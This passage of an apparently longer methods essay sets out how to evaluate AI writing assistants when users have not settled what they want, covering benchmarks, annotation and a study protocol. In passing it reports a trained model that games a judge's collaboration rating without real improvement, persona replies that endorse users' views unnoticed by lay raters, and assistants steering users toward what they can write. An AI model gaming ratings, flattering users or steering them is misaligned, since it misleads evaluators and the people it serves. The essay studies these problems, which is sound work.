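Both methods list what different searchers might want, and each of those searchers may be quite decided. For a single undecided writer, the list should contain only the completions still open to that person. The evaluator also has to decide how much each one counts:

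score = the sum, over possible intents, of (weight of the intent) × (1 if the output satisfies it, 0 if not)

Suppose the writer might settle on a restrained, wry or emotional tone. One draft fits only the emotional tone, and another fits the other two. With equal weights, they score 0.33 and 0.67. If the emotional tone has a weight of 0.6, they score 0.6 and 0.4, and the ranking reverses. Search specialists who tried BloomIntent suggested weighting intents by how often they appear in real follow-up queries. That makes sense for a search engine that shows everyone the same page, but what people usually want may be a poor guide to what this writer wants. The method is easy to run, but the weights are its main weakness.

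### Keeping the spread of labels

When annotators disagree, evaluators often take the majority's answer as the ground truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can be a mistake when more than one answer is reasonable. It recommends letting annotators select every answer they find reasonable and keeping the full distribution of their responses.

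Suppose 70 of 100 annotators say the essay writer wants a formal tone and 30 say wry. If careless errors are left aside, their model implies:

share choosing "formal" = (share who accept only formal) + (share who accept both) × (chance of picking formal when both seem reasonable)

If 70 of 100 annotators choose a formal tone over a wry one, it could be that 70 accept only formal and 30 accept only wry. It could also be that all 100 accept both, and each has a 70% chance of picking formal when they have to choose. A wry draft would satisfy 30 annotators in the first case and all 100 in the second, but the votes could be the same. Asking annotators to select every tone they find reasonable would distinguish the two cases.

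Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge chosen by the usual validation method performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. The study covered toxicity rather than intent, but the same problem arises whenever annotators have to pick one answer from several they consider acceptable.

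The method needs more annotators per session. Its main weakness is that the spread describes the annotators, not the user, so a 70–30 split doesn't mean the writer is undecided or is 70% likely to want a formal tone. An evaluator who can reach the writer could ask them to tick every tone they would accept.

### Scoring what the assistant does about the gap

An evaluator can also score whether the assistant noticed that something was missing and responded suitably. The evaluator needs to know why the detail is missing, but not which tone the writer will eventually want. The middle column of this table draws on the designs that Ram and colleagues found in published systems, and the last column applies them to the essay.

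| Gap in the request | Suitable response | In the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained: the user doesn't mind | Pick something reasonable and let the user change it | Add a title without asking |
| Underexpressed: the user knows but hasn't said | Ask a specific question, or state a guess and invite correction | Ask what the hard lesson was |
| Indeterminate: the user hasn't settled it | Show alternatives, or ask questions that help the user explore | Offer openings in several tones |

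The table is a reasonable starting point for a rubric, but evaluators would still need to test it because Ram and colleagues recorded what designers built rather than what worked best.

Several benchmarks already score the assistant's conduct. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, penalizes guessing when the request was ambiguous. It also penalizes vague questions when the assistant already had enough information to act, so an assistant can't score well just by asking about everything. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, checks whether a question is specific, whether the user could plausibly answer it, and whether it lists the options when there are only a few. The essay assistant's question "What type of unique tone?" fails the second check. The phone agents usually phrased their questions well but often failed to recognize that they needed to ask.

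Other designs suit unsettled intents less well. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the model can ask questions until it gives a final answer, which a judge then scores against a hidden complete question. The missing detail always exists, so asking for it always makes sense. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a simulated user rates from 1 to 5 whether the assistant asked or acted at the right level, so the rating's quality depends on how well the simulation represents an undecided person.

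An agent's behavior is easier to label than a user's intent because it is visible in the transcript. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. Human and model labels for 192 responses agreed with a kappa of 0.92. On one benchmark, with all the important details removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of cases, stated an assumption in 7.6% and showed no awareness in 74.3%.

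An agent can handle an incomplete request well and still produce a poor answer. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice anything missing. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, since agents may mainly notice the most serious gaps. But a rubric that rewarded stated assumptions would still have favoured many of the worse answers.

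A model can also learn to look helpful without becoming more helpful. Kim and colleagues had a judge model rate how well assistants collaborated with DiscoverLLM's simulated users on fiction. Training Qwen3-8B on example conversations raised its rating from 36.2 to 90.4, but its discovery score did not improve. The trained model kept offering options or asking questions, often for three turns in a row. Versions that alternated between exploring and refining did better. *AM-Bench* has the opposite problem, because its completion score counts a task as unfinished when the agent stops to ask for necessary information.

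### Ratings during the work and after it

Repeated ratings can show how quickly an assistant helped and whether the help lasted. Kim and colleagues had people rate the interaction every three turns, and Liang and colleagues had shoppers rate a chatbot again after learning what they had bought. For the essay, an evaluator could combine the two by asking for ratings after every third reply, when the writer accepts the draft, and a week later. Separate questions about how good the draft is and how settled the writer feels would be useful. With three or more rounds of ratings, Heise's method could help separate noise from real change, if its assumptions hold.

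The questions may lead writers to settle sooner, so some writers should work without them. The delayed rating will miss many people who don't return, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 100 writers accept an essay, 70 return a week later, and 56 of these are still happy with it. That is 80% of those who returned, but the share of all 100 could be between 56% and 86%.

### When users and experts value different things

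Users can best judge whether they want the result, annotators can check whether it meets the stated conditions and how the system behaved, and logs show whether people used what they accepted. Averaging these three kinds of evidence into one number would hide the cases where they disagree, which may be the most informative.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, give an example from emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, once by default, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models scored how much each reply soothed the person, offered a different way of seeing the situation ("reframing"), or agreed with the person's view of events and of who was to blame ("endorsing"). The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default, but the friend version endorsed more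 and reframed less, while the therapist version did the reverse.

Ninety-four adults without clinical training then compared replies to 30 of the posts. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). They noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. An evaluator with only the helpfulness ratings would have missed that the replies treated people's problems quite differently.

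This is some evidence that being helpful may take more than satisfying a preference, even a settled one. Someone may firmly want a reply that takes their side and still be better off with one that questions their account. But the study didn't measure whether anyone was better off. The adults were also judging replies to strangers, so their ratings aren't the preferences of the people who needed support. The experts are not a firm standard for endorsement either, since their agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.40. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

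They recommend using user ratings, expert criteria and large-scale scoring by models together, because each measures something different. For example, an editor serving as the expert might notice that an essay could identify a friend. An evaluator should report that judgment separately from whether the essay met the writer's intent.

### What a benchmark should document

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning their validity as measures of abstract concepts. Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) defined their concept, but only 53.4% gave evidence that they measured it, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Applied to a benchmark for still-forming intent, the most relevant ones would require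 its builders to:

- define whose intent they are measuring and at what label time, and say what they leave out
- score separate skills separately, so that a good writer who never asks questions doesn't get the same result as a poor writer who asks good ones
- sample requests so that undecided users are properly represented, and report how many disputed cases they dropped
- explain what they inherit from any older dataset, such as test questions that all have one right answer
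- report sample sizes and uncertainty, and use measures that preserve real variation in subjective labels
- examine the failures to see whether they come from misreading the user or from something else, such as a formatting rule
- explain why the tasks and scores support the claims they want to make.

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item. They suggest publishing the completed checklist with an explanation for anything skipped.

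### A protocol for one essay evaluation

To compare assistants A and B, an evaluator could recruit 400 people who need a personal essay for a real purpose, such as an application or a newsletter, and randomly assign 200 to each assistant. Half of each group would answer questions throughout. The other half would answer only when they accept the essay and again a week later. Comparing the two halves would show whether the earlier questions affected the results.

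| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Writers in the questioned half | Mark each of eight features, such as tone, length and ending, as "decided", "don't mind" or "not decided", and write down what they have decided |
| After every third reply | Writers in the questioned half | Rate the latest draft from 1 to 7 and update their marks |
| At acceptance | All writers | List what the essay has to do, then read five new openings in different tones and tick every one they would use |
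| A week later | All writers | Reread the essay, say whether they would still use it, update their list, and tick the openings again |
| After the study | Annotators who don't know which assistant is which | Check essays against the writers' lists, and judge each reply after reading only the conversation up to that point |

The assistants never see the marks. Comparing the marks with the request shows what kind of gap each missing detail is. The annotators who judge the replies need this information to decide whether the assistant should have asked, chosen or shown options.

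For each assistant, the evaluator then computes the share of conditions from the request, from acceptance and from a week later that its essays met, as in the opening table. The request row comes only from the questioned half. The other results are the share of writers who would still use their essay, the share of gaps each assistant handled suitably, and how often each group ticked each opening. Everyone sees the same five openings, so a clear difference between the groups would suggest that the assistants had shaped what people wanted.

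If about 80% of writers would still use their essay and nearly all the writers return, the margin of error on the difference between the assistants is about eight percentage points either way, so a five-point lead would be inconclusive. The evaluator should also report the range of results that the missing answers could have produced.

If B's essays meet more of the conditions at acceptance, and clearly more of its users would still use them a week later, the evaluator can say that B was more helpful to people writing this kind of essay. If B leads only at acceptance, the evaluator should claim only that B served its users better at the time. If the two groups tick very different openings, B's lead at acceptance may come partly from steering people towards essays it could write, and the evaluator should report that difference next to the score.

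If B handled more gaps suitably, that would support a narrower claim about intent alignment, that B behaved like an assistant trying to find out what its users wanted. Training on a similar rubric could produce the same behaviour, so the evaluator should add some requests where the most suitable tone is one the assistant writes badly. An assistant that offers this tone and says it writes it badly gives better evidence that it is trying to serve the writer than one that offers only the tones it writes well, although the second assistant may not have thought of the more suitable tone.
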